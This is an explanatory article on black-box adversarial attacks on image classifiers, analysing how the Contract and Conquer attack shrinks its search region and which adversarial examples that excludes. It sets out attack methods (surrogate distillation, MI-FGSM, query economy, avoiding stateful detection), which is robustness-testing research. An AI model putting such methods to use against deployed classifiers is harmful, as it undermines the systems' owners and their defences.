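# Shrinking the Search Region in Black-Box Adversarial Attacks

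## What a black-box attack searches for, and where

A black-box adversarial attack looks for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker can send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, and the change is often too slight for a person to notice. For example, Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, shows a photograph of a hog that a standard network labels, with high confidence, as an airliner. Researchers use these attacks to test how robust a model is. The black-box restriction reflects the situation of anyone who can access a commercial model only through its public interface.

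An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, which in this field usually lie between 0 and 1. Write T for the target model (the classifier under attack), x for an image that T classifies correctly, and y for its true class. An input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ and T(x′) ≠ y.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) use essentially this definition in *Contract And Conquer*. The number δ is the perturbation budget, the largest distance from x at which a changed image still counts; other papers write ε or R for it. T must classify x correctly, or the unchanged image would already qualify. The definition also assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class, so any new output from T is wrong. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks.

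Two distances are commonly used. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image of three grey pixels changes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the changes are 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04 and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. A change can be smaller than another by one distance and larger by the other. Moving all three pixels by 0.04 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.04 and an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, whereas moving one pixel by 0.06 gives 0.06 for both.

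An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder because the region of inputs that T assigns to a given class is usually narrow and isolated, as Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) point out in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*.

### What comes back from a query

A query is one input sent to T and the answer T returns. Some interfaces return only the class label, others return a score for every class, and many commercial ones return scores for only the few most likely classes.

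The difference matters because an attacker can see progress in the scores before the label changes. Suppose T gives the hog photograph a score of 0.70 for "hog" and 0.20 for the runner-up, so the gap between them, called the margin, is 0.50. After a trial change, the scores are 0.64 and 0.24, and the margin is 0.40. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "hog" both times and learns very little.

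Score-based attacks use that signal. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe the standard loop. The attack proposes a new input within distance δ of x, queries it, and keeps it if the margin has fallen. It stops when the margin turns negative or the queries run out. Some attacks choose each proposal by estimating slopes from small differences in score. Others use random trial, such as the well-known Square Attack, which changes random square patches.

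Decision-based attacks use only labels and usually search in the opposite direction. The attacker starts from an input that T already misclassifies, often far from x, and moves it towards x while the wrong label holds. Swaminathan and Akgün, for example, start from a picture of a bee-eater and move it towards a picture of a spoonbill for as long as the model still labels it "bee-eater". These attacks need many queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, gives round figures of thousands for decision-based attacks and dozens for the strongest score-based ones. But access to a score does not always help. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to an interface that returned only the top score, it mostly did worse at targeted attacks than an existing method that ignored the score and used the label.

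Transfer-based attacks get round the shortage of information by attacking a different model, and three ideas from machine learning explain how.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is, and its gradient is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the input. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to push every pixel.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. The attacker usually takes a step along the gradient, moves the result back to within δ of x if it is farther away than that, and repeats.

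Knowledge distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The attacker collects T's labels or scores for a set of inputs and fits a surrogate model to them until its outputs nearly match T's.

The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting adversarial example also fools T. It often does, even when the two models have different architectures. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) benchmarked 59 attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that success depends heavily on how well the surrogate matches the target. A pure transfer attack sends T nothing until the final attempt, but many attacks combine a surrogate with queries to T. In the benchmark, these combined attacks performed best among both the score-based and the decision-based methods. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack, Contract and Conquer, also combines the two. It distils T into a surrogate, tests each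 candidate on T, and restricts where the next candidate may lie.

### Three distances that share a name

That restriction introduces a second radius, and it is easy to confuse with two other quantities.

The perturbation budget δ is part of the definition of success, because an adversarial input counts only if it lies within distance δ of the original image x. An attack has a search region, the set of inputs from which the attacker may take the next candidate. This region can be the whole ball of radius δ around x or a smaller part of that ball around the latest candidate. The sampling scale is the typical size of a single random trial change.

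A two-pixel image shows how the budget, the search region and the size of the trial changes differ. Let x be (0.50, 0.50) and let the budget δ be 0.10 in ℓ∞ distance, so that every valid adversarial example lies in a square from 0.40 to 0.60 in each pixel. The latest candidate is (0.58, 0.50), which T still classifies correctly. The attack's rule now allows a distance of 0.05 from that candidate. The search region is therefore a rectangle from 0.53 to 0.60 in the first pixel, where the budget sets the upper limit, and from 0.45 to 0.55 in the second. Within this region, the attacker makes trial changes of 0.01.

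An adversarial example at (0.42, 0.50) counts because it is 0.08 from x, but it is 0.16 from the current candidate, so the next candidate cannot be there. If the attacker instead keeps the whole square as the search region and the same trial changes of 0.01, sixteen steps to the left reach the adversarial example. No rule prevents those steps, although the answers from T may give the attacker no reason to go left. Halving the sampling scale to 0.005 would double the number of steps but would not exclude any part of the square.

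Much of the literature needs only two of these three quantities. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the attacker adds a random change of size μ, the sampling scale, to the current input and projects the result back into a ball around x whose radius R is the budget. The search region is the whole ball, so it is not defined separately. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the failure rate of one gradient-estimating attack rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

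### Why the search has to be economical

An attacker with unlimited queries could search the whole ball, and such attackers exist, for example where a model runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware. Suya and colleagues list the more usual constraints: interfaces limit the rate of requests, each request may cost money, and making many requests looks suspicious. Swaminathan and Akgün put practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries.

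Defenders can make it harder for attackers to avoid suspicion by storing past queries and looking for clusters, because an attack's queries resemble one another far more than ordinary queries do. Decision-based attacks are especially easy to detect this way, since they often send up to tens of thousands of near-identical inputs, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). Fu and colleagues observe that this kind of detection pushes attackers to use fewer queries, even if the attack takes longer.

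Attacking with few queries is hard because images have so many dimensions. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, are only 32 by 32 pixels, but with three colour values per pixel, each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Royer notes that BOBYQA, a respected general-purpose solver for problems without gradients, typically handles up to a few hundred variables.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early attack that estimates gradients from scores, uses two queries to estimate the slope for each pixel value, one with the value nudged up and one with it nudged down. A full gradient therefore takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 536,406 for an image of 299 by 299 pixels, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients, so *ZOO* updates only a small batch of pixel values at a time. Estimating slopes along random directions avoids the need for two queries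 per pixel value at each step, but more dimensions still require more steps. *AutoZOOM* (2018) cites a convergence rate of √(d/n) for such methods after n steps in d dimensions, so ten times as many dimensions require about ten times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

These figures are for searches that treat every direction alike. Good attacks exploit the structure of images, and Suya and colleagues report that score-based attacks find many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries. But Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every method in their benchmark either failed or needed many queries. They attributed this to the images' distance from the decision boundary, where T's answer changes.

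High dimension also magnifies the effect of a change in radius on volume. Shrinking a cube's radius by 1% in three dimensions leaves 97% of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions it leaves 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Volume exaggerates both the work saved and the perturbations excluded, because no sensible attack samples the ball evenly. Even so, a rule that trims the radius only slightly can restrict the search substantially.

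### How to tell whether an attack is good

Three measures recur in the experiments. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the query limit. The query count is the average number of queries per attacked input. The mean distance is the average distance from x to the closest adversarial example found, measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Chistyakova and Pautov compared label-only attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, with a vision transformer (a common type of image network) as the target. PAR, an attack designed for vision transformers, and Contract and Conquer both succeeded on every picture, but PAR needed 322 queries on average and Contract and Conquer needed 489. PAR's mean ℓ∞ distance was larger, at 0.889 against 0.165, while its mean ℓ2 distance was smaller, at 38.8 against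 49.3. A third attack, AdvViT, had the smallest mean ℓ2 distance of all, 34.5, but failed on a quarter of the pictures.

A success rate also means little unless δ is given. PAR has a 100% success rate, but its adversarial examples have a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.889. Since no pixel value can move by more than 1, at most 14% of them can lie within 0.2 of the original, so PAR's success rate under a budget of 0.2 would have been at most 14%. Definitions of success also differ. Swaminathan and Akgün count an attack as successful when it has cut the starting distance by a chosen percentage within the query limit. None of the three measures includes the attacker's own computing time, which favours attacks that train surrogates. Suya and colleagues criticise this omission.

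Shrinking the search region is meant to improve results on these measures by using the remaining queries close to the latest candidate. How many queries does a smaller region save, and which adversarial examples within the budget does it exclude?

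## The rule that shrinks the region around the latest candidate

Contract and Conquer works in rounds of distillation, attack and test. If T still gives the right class for a candidate, the attacker adds that candidate to the surrogate's training data, shrinks the search region, and starts the next round.

### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the attacker draws 10,000 images at random from a separate collection, picks the 299 closest to x, and queries T for their classes. With x itself, that makes 300 labelled inputs. On ImageNet, where Chistyakova and Pautov allow 500 queries per image, this step uses about three-fifths of them before the attacker has a candidate to test. The initial set must have been smaller in some of the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the limit was 300 queries.

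The attacker then trains the surrogate, a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network), for up to 100 passes through the labelled inputs, aiming for its answers to match T's on all of them.

Next comes the white-box attack on the surrogate. Contract and Conquer uses MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). Write u_k for the working image after k steps, starting from u_0 = x, and L for the surrogate's loss on the true class y. Each step makes two updates:

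g_(k+1) = μ g_k + ∇L(u_k) / ‖∇L(u_k)‖₁

u_(k+1) = Proj[ u_k + α sign(g_(k+1)) ]

The first line keeps a running total g of the gradients, starting from zero. Dong and colleagues noticed that the size of the gradient varied a lot between steps, so they divided each gradient by the sum of its absolute values to give every step equal weight in the total. The number μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. Contract and Conquer uses μ = 1, which keeps all of it.

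The second line moves the image. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, up or down, so every value with a non-zero total moves by the same amount α. Proj then projects the result back into the search region. Contract and Conquer takes three steps and sets α to a third of the current radius.

Momentum matters when the gradient changes direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, δ is 0.25, and the scaled gradients over the three steps are (0.6, −0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The running totals are (0.6, −0.4), (1.3, −0.1) and (1.8, 0.4). The first pixel goes up three times and ends 0.25 higher. The second goes down twice and then up, and ends 0.083 lower. Without momentum, the second pixel would have gone down once and then up twice, and ended 0.083 higher.

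This inertia is meant to help the result transfer to other models. A single large step follows the surrogate only roughly and often fails to fool it. Many small steps without momentum fool the surrogate almost every time, but they exploit quirks that other models do not share. Dong and colleagues attacked one ImageNet network, Inception v3, and tested the results on another, Inception v4. The single step fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, the small steps without momentum 22.8%, and MI-FGSM 48.8%. More than half of the MI-FGSM examples still failed to transfer, so an attacker might want to correct the surrogate and try again.

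MI-FGSM outputs the candidate z_j, and the attacker uses one query to see how T classifies it. In the May 2026 slides, the attack stops if T and the surrogate give z_j the same wrong label. This is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example. If x shows a hog, the surrogate labels z_j "airliner" and T labels it "warthog", the attacker has already succeeded because T is wrong, but the test as written treats the round as a failure. A sensible implementation would stop in this case too.

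If the test fails, the attacker adds z_j to the training data with T's answer and shrinks the search region.

### What happens to the region

After a failed round j, the new search region is

{inputs within δ of x} ∩ {inputs within ρ_j of z_j}, where ρ_j = t ‖z_j − z_(j−1)‖ and z_0 = x.

All distances here are ℓ∞ distances, and the contraction factor t is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Chistyakova and Pautov use t = 0.99. Their slides list the budget δ as 0.250. The settings published in March 2026 listed it as 0.125, but the published results cannot have used that budget, because the mean distance against the vision transformer was 0.165.

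In ℓ∞ distance, both sets are boxes, so the region is a box too. Each pixel value has a lower and an upper limit, and the projection just clips it to those limits.

An image with a single grey pixel can illustrate the rule. Let its original value x be 0.50, so the budget allows values from 0.25 to 0.75.

- The first candidate is 0.75, a move of 0.25. The new radius is 0.2475 and the region runs from 0.5025 to 0.75.
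- The second candidate is 0.55, a move of 0.20. The radius is 0.198 and the region runs from 0.352 to 0.748.
- The third candidate is 0.65, a move of 0.10. The radius is 0.099 and the region runs from 0.551 to 0.749.

After the first round, the radius is only 1% smaller than δ, but the region is half as long, mostly because the centre has moved to the edge of the budget, where half of the new ball falls outside the ball around x. In a full image, the same happens to the range of every pixel value that moved to the edge of its budget.

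The second region contains values from 0.352 to 0.5025 that the first one excluded, so the regions are not nested. The rule intersects each new ball with the original ball around x rather than with the previous region. An input excluded in one round can therefore return in a later one if the candidates move towards it. The radius keeps shrinking, however, which limits how far the candidates can still move.

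Within one run the radius can never grow. The next candidate has to lie within ρ_j of z_j, so the next move is at most ρ_j long, and the next radius is at most t times that. Applying this round after round gives a cap:

ρ_j ≤ t^j δ.

For δ = 0.25, the cap falls as follows.

| Failed rounds | Cap with t = 0.99 | Cap with t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2475 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.2354 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 0.2045 | 0.00000024 |
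| 200 | 0.0335 | practically zero |

With t = 0.5, the search is over almost at once. After six failed rounds, the region extends less than 1/255 (about 0.0039) in either direction, which is the step between colour values in ordinary image files. With t = 0.99, the cap takes 414 rounds to shrink that far. An attacker with 500 queries who uses 300 on the first labels has 200 left, so at one candidate per round the cap never falls below 0.0335.

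The cap gives the slowest rate at which the radius can shrink. The actual radius depends on how far the last candidate moved, and one short move limits every later radius. As the attack is described, the candidate can be any of the three points that MI-FGSM passes through. If the first step already fools the surrogate and the attacker stops there, z_1 lies only 0.083 from x and the next radius is 0.0825. The cap would take 111 rounds to fall to that level. A contraction factor of 0.99 therefore means that the radius falls by at least 1% per round.

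However, a single pixel can keep the radius large. If one value moves the full distance and all the others stay the same, the radius falls by only 1%.

### Why shrinking goes with retraining

The surrogate starts with 299 neighbouring images, the closest of 10,000, but two different photographs almost always differ by more than 0.25 in at least one pixel value. So at first x is usually the only labelled input inside the budget, and the surrogate's predictions elsewhere in the ball are largely extrapolation.

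Each failed candidate adds a labelled input inside the ball, at a point where the surrogate was wrong. After retraining, the surrogate should agree with T at z_j. Both models' scores change gradually as the input changes, so the models should also agree at inputs close to z_j, though this becomes less certain with distance.

If the attacker retrained the surrogate without shrinking the region, the next candidate could land far from the latest correction. In the one-pixel example, a surrogate corrected at 0.75 could produce its next candidate at 0.30, at the other end of the budget, where the correction is of little use. If that candidate also failed, the attacker would have two corrected points far apart and know little about the values between them. Shrinking the region keeps the next candidate nearer to the latest correction.

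Shrinking without retraining would be worse. The surrogate would still misclassify z_j, the centre of the new region, so the attack could return z_j again. The distance moved would then be zero, and so would every later radius. Successful retraining prevents this, because T normally classifies a failed candidate correctly and the corrected surrogate then does too.

The pairing can make the attack on the surrogate fail. If the surrogate now classifies z_j correctly, it also classifies points very close to z_j correctly, so a small enough region may contain nothing that fools it. The convergence guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

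### Ten starts, and a restart after success

The rule as written follows one candidate per round, but in practice the attack produces ten at a time, mainly for speed. To keep the ten from being nearly identical, the attacker starts each from a different point by adding a random shift between −δ and δ to every pixel value of x.

A batch of ten candidates uses ten queries, so the 200 queries left after the first labelling allow 20 rounds instead of 200, and the cap with t = 0.99 ends at 0.2045. The random shifts can also lengthen the first move, because a start at one edge of the budget and a candidate at the opposite edge are 2δ, or 0.5, apart. If each candidate's first move is measured from its own shifted start, the cap doubles to 0.495 after one round and 0.409 after twenty, which is still large enough to cover the whole ball from a candidate in the middle.

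Chistyakova and Pautov give the contraction rule for a single candidate but do not explain how it applies to ten. The attacker could give each candidate its own region or centre one shared region on one of them. Anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose, and the choice affects how much the search region shrinks.

The attack can continue after it finds an adversarial example. If queries remain, the attacker lowers δ and restarts to look for an example closer to x. This is probably one reason the average query counts are close to the limit. A restart follows a success and shrinks the search region around x, whereas a contraction follows a failure and shrinks it around z_j. A restart also resets the radius. If an attacker has contracted the region to a radius of 0.10 and restarts with δ = 0.20, the new run begins with the whole ball of radius 0.20 around x.

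### The same loop without shrinking

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024), which Pautov also worked on, retrained a surrogate on failed attempts before the contraction rule was introduced. It uses T's full list of scores. The loop is the same as in Contract and Conquer, but the white-box attack is projected gradient descent, which takes sign steps and projects like MI-FGSM but has no momentum. The attack takes ten steps of 0.005 with δ = 0.05.

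That attack always projects onto the full ball of radius δ around x, so the search region stays the same in every round.

Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the attack needed 32.8 queries on average to find its first adversarial example, while Square Attack needed 368, even with a budget twice as large. The result depended heavily on the surrogate. The average of 32.8 came from a network with three convolutional layers, which started from 10 labelled images and produced 10 candidates per round. With a ResNet-18, the type that Contract and Conquer later used, the average rose to 530, and with the larger ResNet-34 it rose to 4,160. When the small network started with 5 images and produced 5 candidates per round, the attack failed. The ResNet-18 surrogate began with 600 labelled images, so its average of 530 cannot include all of those labels for every attacked image.

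Lukyanov and colleagues also measured how much the retraining helped. They fixed the total at 200 queries and moved ten more of them into the training data each round. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the candidates was 66% after the first round, 68% after the tenth and 72% after the nineteenth. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 84% to 90%. More local data helped, but a surrogate trained on very few images already achieved most of the success in the first round.

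*Knowledge Distillation in Local-Region for Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Lukianov, Perminov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in Russian by the same four researchers, extends the attack to targets that return only a label. The "local region" is again the full ball around x, with its radius δ fixed at 0.05. With labels only, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, using 69.2 queries on average, and 95.4% of the time on CIFAR-100, using 48.1. RayS, an existing label-only attack, had a higher success rate on CIFAR-10 (98%) but needed 574 queries.

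For targets that return scores, Lukianov and colleagues report averages of 32.8 and 24 queries, the same as in 2024. But the accuracy they give for the CIFAR-10 target rose from 82% to 92%, and for the CIFAR-100 target from 47% to 75%. Identical averages against such different targets would be surprising, so these two figures probably don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

The 2025 article has no theorem, but the 2024 paper proves that the attack succeeds after a finite number of rounds if the surrogate closely matches T's scores on all its training data, the difference between the two models has bounded slopes, and every attack on the surrogate succeeds. The proof covers only targets that return scores, and it does not give the number of rounds.

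The number is missing because of how the proof works. An endless sequence of candidates in a bounded region cannot stay spread out for ever, so eventually a new candidate falls very close to an old one. The surrogate has learnt T's scores at the old one, so it must be nearly right at the new one, and an input that fools the surrogate then fools T. But this can take an extremely large number of rounds when there are thousands of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the box of permitted changes has 2 to the power 3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits, and any two corners are 2δ apart in ℓ∞ distance. A sequence that visited the corners one by one could go on for that many rounds before any two candidates came close.

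The contraction rule removes this possibility by limiting the distance between consecutive candidates and shrinking that limit on a fixed schedule. With δ = 0.25 and t = 0.99, a single chain of candidates that starts at x cannot move by more than 0.0335 in any round after round 200, whatever direction the surrogate gives. This schedule lets Chistyakova and Pautov replace "some finite number of rounds" with a formula.

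## Which adversarial examples a shrinking region can no longer reach

The cap on each move also limits the total distance candidates can travel, so some adversarial examples within the budget can become unreachable, however many queries the attacker has left. Chistyakova and Pautov do not work out which ones, but a short calculation from their rule gives the answer.

### How far the candidates can still travel

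Let r be the length of the first move, from x to z_1. If z_1 fails, the second move can be at most tr long, the third at most t²r, and so on. The distance from z_1 to any later candidate is therefore less than

tr + t²r + t³r + … = rt/(1 − t).

The reachable set contains every input that some sequence of permitted candidates could still reach. After z_1 fails, these are the inputs within δ of x and less than rt/(1 − t) from z_1. The attacker can't go farther because the remaining moves always add up to less than rt/(1 − t). The attacker can reach any input in this set by moving straight toward it, making the longest permitted move each time and a shorter one at the end. This route stays within the budget because a box contains the straight line between any two of its points.

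The input farthest from z_1 lies on the other side of x, at a distance of r + δ. The whole ball stays reachable only if rt/(1 − t) is at least r + δ, which rearranges to

t ≥ (r + δ)/(2r + δ).

(If t exactly equals this value, the candidates can get as close as they like to the far edge but never touch it.)

If the first candidate reaches the edge of the budget, r = δ and t must be at least 2/3. If it goes halfway, t must be at least 3/4. If it stops after one step of MI-FGSM, at a third of the budget, t must be at least 4/5. A shorter first move requires a larger t because it lowers the limit on every later move.

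With t = 0.99, the candidates can travel up to 99 times the length of the first move, so the whole ball stays reachable unless the first move is shorter than δ/98. That threshold is about 0.0013 for the budget of 0.125 listed in March 2026 and 0.0026 for the budget of 0.25 in the slides, both less than one step between colour values. A factor of 0.99 therefore excludes almost nothing at the start.

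A low factor can exclude nearly all of the ball. Suppose t = 0.5 and the first candidate, z_1, has moved every pixel value to the edge of its budget. Later candidates can move each value back towards its original level but not past it, so if z_1 made a pixel lighter, none of them can make it darker than it was in x. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the reachable set is 1/2^3072 of the ball's volume.

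### One pixel, two contraction factors

Suppose an image has a single grey pixel and we measure changes in units of the budget, so that x = 0 and δ = 1. T misclassifies the image only when the change is between −1 and −0.8. The surrogate misclassifies it on the positive side instead, and the first candidate is +1. T classifies this candidate correctly, so the region shrinks.

With t = 0.5, the new region runs from 0.5 to 1. If the attacker goes as far left as possible every time, the candidates are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They never pass 0, so no number of additional queries would find the adversarial examples.

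With t = 0.8, the candidates can go 1, 0.2, −0.44, −0.952, in moves of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and the fourth candidate succeeds. The candidates can eventually reach −0.8 with any t above about 0.643, a threshold slightly lower than the 2/3 that keeps the whole ball reachable.

One short move can undo this. Suppose t is still 0.8 but the second candidate is 0.9 instead of 0.2. That move is only 0.1 long, so the next radius is 0.08. All later moves together cover less than 0.4, so no later candidate can fall below 0.5. The formula for the reachable set applies again after every failed round, with the length of the latest move in place of r, so a factor that was large enough after the first candidate may be too small after the second.

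With t = 0.99, the same short move leaves a total of 9.9, which is more than enough to reach −0.8, but getting there would take 19 more rounds even if every move were as long as possible and to the left. An attack that tests ten candidates per round has about 20 rounds in all, and this one has used two. After the remaining 18, the candidate could be no lower than −0.74. With a high contraction factor, the query limit can therefore exclude adversarial examples that are reachable according to the formula.

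The starting point of each white-box attack also affects which examples it can reach. In the published equations, MI-FGSM starts from x in every round, and its three steps together cover at most the current radius. In the example with t = 0.8, the region before the fourth candidate runs from −0.952 to 0.072, but three steps from x reach only −0.512. T is correct at that point, which is only 0.072 from the previous candidate. All later moves add up to less than 0.288, so the attack can't quite reach −0.8. If MI-FGSM started from the latest candidate instead, the same three steps would go from −0.44 to −0.952 and succeed. With t = 0.99, the starting point makes no difference in this example, since the candidates can be 1, 0.01 and −0.97 either way. For a much smaller t, it is probably better to start each round from the latest candidate.

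### Reachable inputs that the attack never visits

So far the candidates have gone left whenever the rule allowed it. In the real attack, the surrogate's gradients choose the direction.

After the failure at +1, the surrogate has T's labels for 0 and +1, both correct. It has no labelled input to the left of 0 within the budget, so its training data doesn't show that T errs there. If the retrained surrogate still misclassifies 0.7, that may be the next candidate. T classifies it correctly, and the region contracts again, excluding −0.9, which was reachable until then.

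Scores would help here. If T's score for the correct class is lower at 0 than at +1, the surrogate can learn that the score falls towards the left.

The right direction is harder to find in an image with more pixels, because an adversarial example may need many values to change together. But the attacker needs only one adversarial example, and an image may have them in many directions, so the attack can still succeed after the shrinking region excludes some of them if the candidates find another. Chistyakova and Pautov report a 100% success rate in all their experiments, so the contraction evidently left at least one adversarial example within reach for each of those images. They used t = 0.99 throughout, so their results don't show how many images the attack would fail on with a lower factor.

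### How quickly the chance of success can fall

There is a general theory of what a random search method must do to avoid missing part of its search space. Two sequences of trials illustrate the main idea.

If the attacker in the one-pixel example drew values at random from the whole range, each trial would have a 10% chance of success, whatever happened before, because T errs on a tenth of the range. The chance that n trials all fail would be 0.9 to the power n, so 44 trials would give the attacker just over a 99% chance of at least one success.

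Now suppose the chance starts at 10% and halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance that every trial fails is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which levels off at about 0.81. The attacker has an 18.2% chance of succeeding within five trials, and an endless supply of further trials raises it only to 18.7%.

The chances in the halving sequence add up to only 0.2. If they added up to infinity, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually, but it could take a very large number of trials. For example, if the chance on trial k is 10% divided by k, the chances add up to infinity, but the attacker would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ trials for a 99% chance of success.

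Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, turned this into a condition for finding the minimum of a function. Let S be the set to search, and let μ_k(A) be the chance that trial k lands in a part A of it. For every A with positive volume, the condition requires that

(1 − μ_0(A)) × (1 − μ_1(A)) × (1 − μ_2(A)) × … = 0.

In other words, the search must eventually sample every such part with probability 1. If a method meets this condition and never replaces a point with a worse one, the probability that it is within the required tolerance of the best value tends to 1. The proof is short because the product is an upper bound on the probability that every trial so far has missed the good points.

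The requirement of positive volume excludes isolated points. Solis and Wets give the example of a function that equals x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it drops to −10. A random trial has no chance of landing exactly on 1. Adversarial examples are rarely this isolated. A neural network's scores normally change continuously, so if a wrong class clearly has the highest score at one input, it also has the highest score at all inputs close enough to it, though these may fill only a tiny volume.

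The figure of 44 trials comes from a formula in the same paper. If every trial has at least a chance m of success, the attacker needs at least ln β / ln(1 − m) trials to bring the chance of failure down to β. With m = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this gives 43.7. But Solis and Wets warn that m is seldom known when random search is needed, and an attacker has the same problem. After 44 failures, the ball may contain no adversarial examples, or they may fill much less than a tenth of it.

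Methods that draw their trials from only part of S fail the condition, and Solis and Wets say it is easy to construct a function that traps any one of them. The one-pixel example with t = 0.5 is such a function, because once +1 has failed, every later candidate has zero chance of landing between −1 and −0.8.

Solis and Wets also give a condition under which local methods converge. Every step must have at least a fixed chance of landing in the target or moving at least a fixed distance closer to it. A radius that shrinks towards zero eventually violates this, because no step can gain more than the radius. They describe one local method, by Guimier, that meets the condition. It keeps its radius above a positive minimum and applies only to functions without separate valleys.

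Contract and Conquer chooses its candidates with a surrogate, so its convergence guarantee does not depend on covering the whole ball and can still hold when the random-search condition fails. Without that condition, however, if the assumptions about the surrogate fail, the attacker cannot rely on the argument that enough trials will eventually find every sizeable group of adversarial examples.

### What fifty years of region contraction have shown

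Shrinking the search region is much older than adversarial attacks. In 1973, Rein Luus and T. H. I. Jaakola published the Luus-Jaakola method for engineering problems. *Estimation of Parameters in 3-Parameter Weibull Probability Distribution Functions* (Luus and Jammer, 2005) describes the procedure, which samples random points over a region, centres the next region on the best point, and multiplies the region's size by a fixed factor, such as 0.95.

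The Luus–Jaakola region shrinks on a fixed schedule, whereas the radius in Contract and Conquer depends on the last distance moved. A short move therefore limits later moves much less in Luus–Jaakola, the older method. With the earlier candidates, 1 and 0.9, and a factor of 0.8, the next Luus–Jaakola region extends 0.64 from its centre. All later moves can total at most 3.2, so −0.8 remains reachable. Under Contract and Conquer's rule, they can total at most 0.4, which is too little to reach −0.8.

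Spaans and Luus (1992), in *Importance of Search-Domain Reduction in Random Optimization*, tested how the factor affects the result. They minimised the function in a standard transformer-design problem, whose lowest value is 135.0760. Each search ran for 200 iterations, with between 50 and 1,000 random points per iteration. These are some of the lowest values they found:

| Reduction factor | 1,000 points per iteration | 50 points per iteration |
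|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no shrinking) | 135.6727 | 137.6978 |
| 0.99 | 135.1245 | 135.2087 |
| 0.95 | 135.0766 | 135.0760 |
| 0.92 | 135.0760 | 135.2600 |
| 0.90 | 135.0760 | 135.9201 |
| 0.85 | 135.0764 | 135.0962 |

Without shrinking, even 200,000 points were not enough to get close to the optimum. With a shrinking factor of 0.95, 10,000 points were enough to find it to four decimal places. In an earlier search of the same region without shrinking, Sarma was still 0.02% above the optimum after nine million function evaluations.

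Shrinking the region quickly was safe with 1,000 points per iteration but unreliable with 50. At a factor of 0.90, the region's width falls to 12% of its original size after 20 iterations, and a search with 50 points per iteration has tried only 1,000 points by then. If the best of those points is far from the optimum, the optimum may already be outside the region. With 50 points, however, a factor of 0.85 did better than 0.90 despite shrinking the region faster, so the results in the table are too erratic to show the exact factor at which shrinking becomes too fast.

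With 50 points, even the worst result with shrinking was much better than the result without it. This is strong evidence for shrinking on a problem with five free variables and a numerical value at every point, because the search can use the best of the 50 values to decide where to move its centre. A black-box attack on a label-only target can't rank its points this way.

*On the convergence of the LJ search method* (Gopalakrishnan Nair, 1979) also supports the method with a proof that it converges for unconstrained problems. But the method can converge without finding the global minimum. When the permitted moves add up to a finite distance, the centres must converge to some point, and so must Contract and Conquer's candidates if the rounds continue indefinitely. Suppose a function has a broad, shallow valley and a narrow, deep one that fills 1% of the region. Fifty random points all miss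 the narrow valley 61% of the time, and the region then starts to shrink around the broad one.

In practice, users of the method repeat the contraction in several passes. Luus and Jammer ran 25 passes of 21 iterations to fit a formula to the lifetimes of products such as light bulbs. From the third pass on, they set the initial region for each parameter to the distance that parameter had moved in the previous pass. This resembles Contract and Conquer's rule and has the same weakness if the first pass converges to the wrong place. The later passes made the answer more precise but did not search the whole original region again.

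### When a smaller region improves the odds

Shrinking the region raises the chance of success per trial if the adversarial examples remain inside it. In the one-pixel example, a random trial from the whole range succeeds 10% of the time. The adversarial examples are all in the left half, so searching only that half doubles the chance to 20%, while searching only the right half reduces it to zero.

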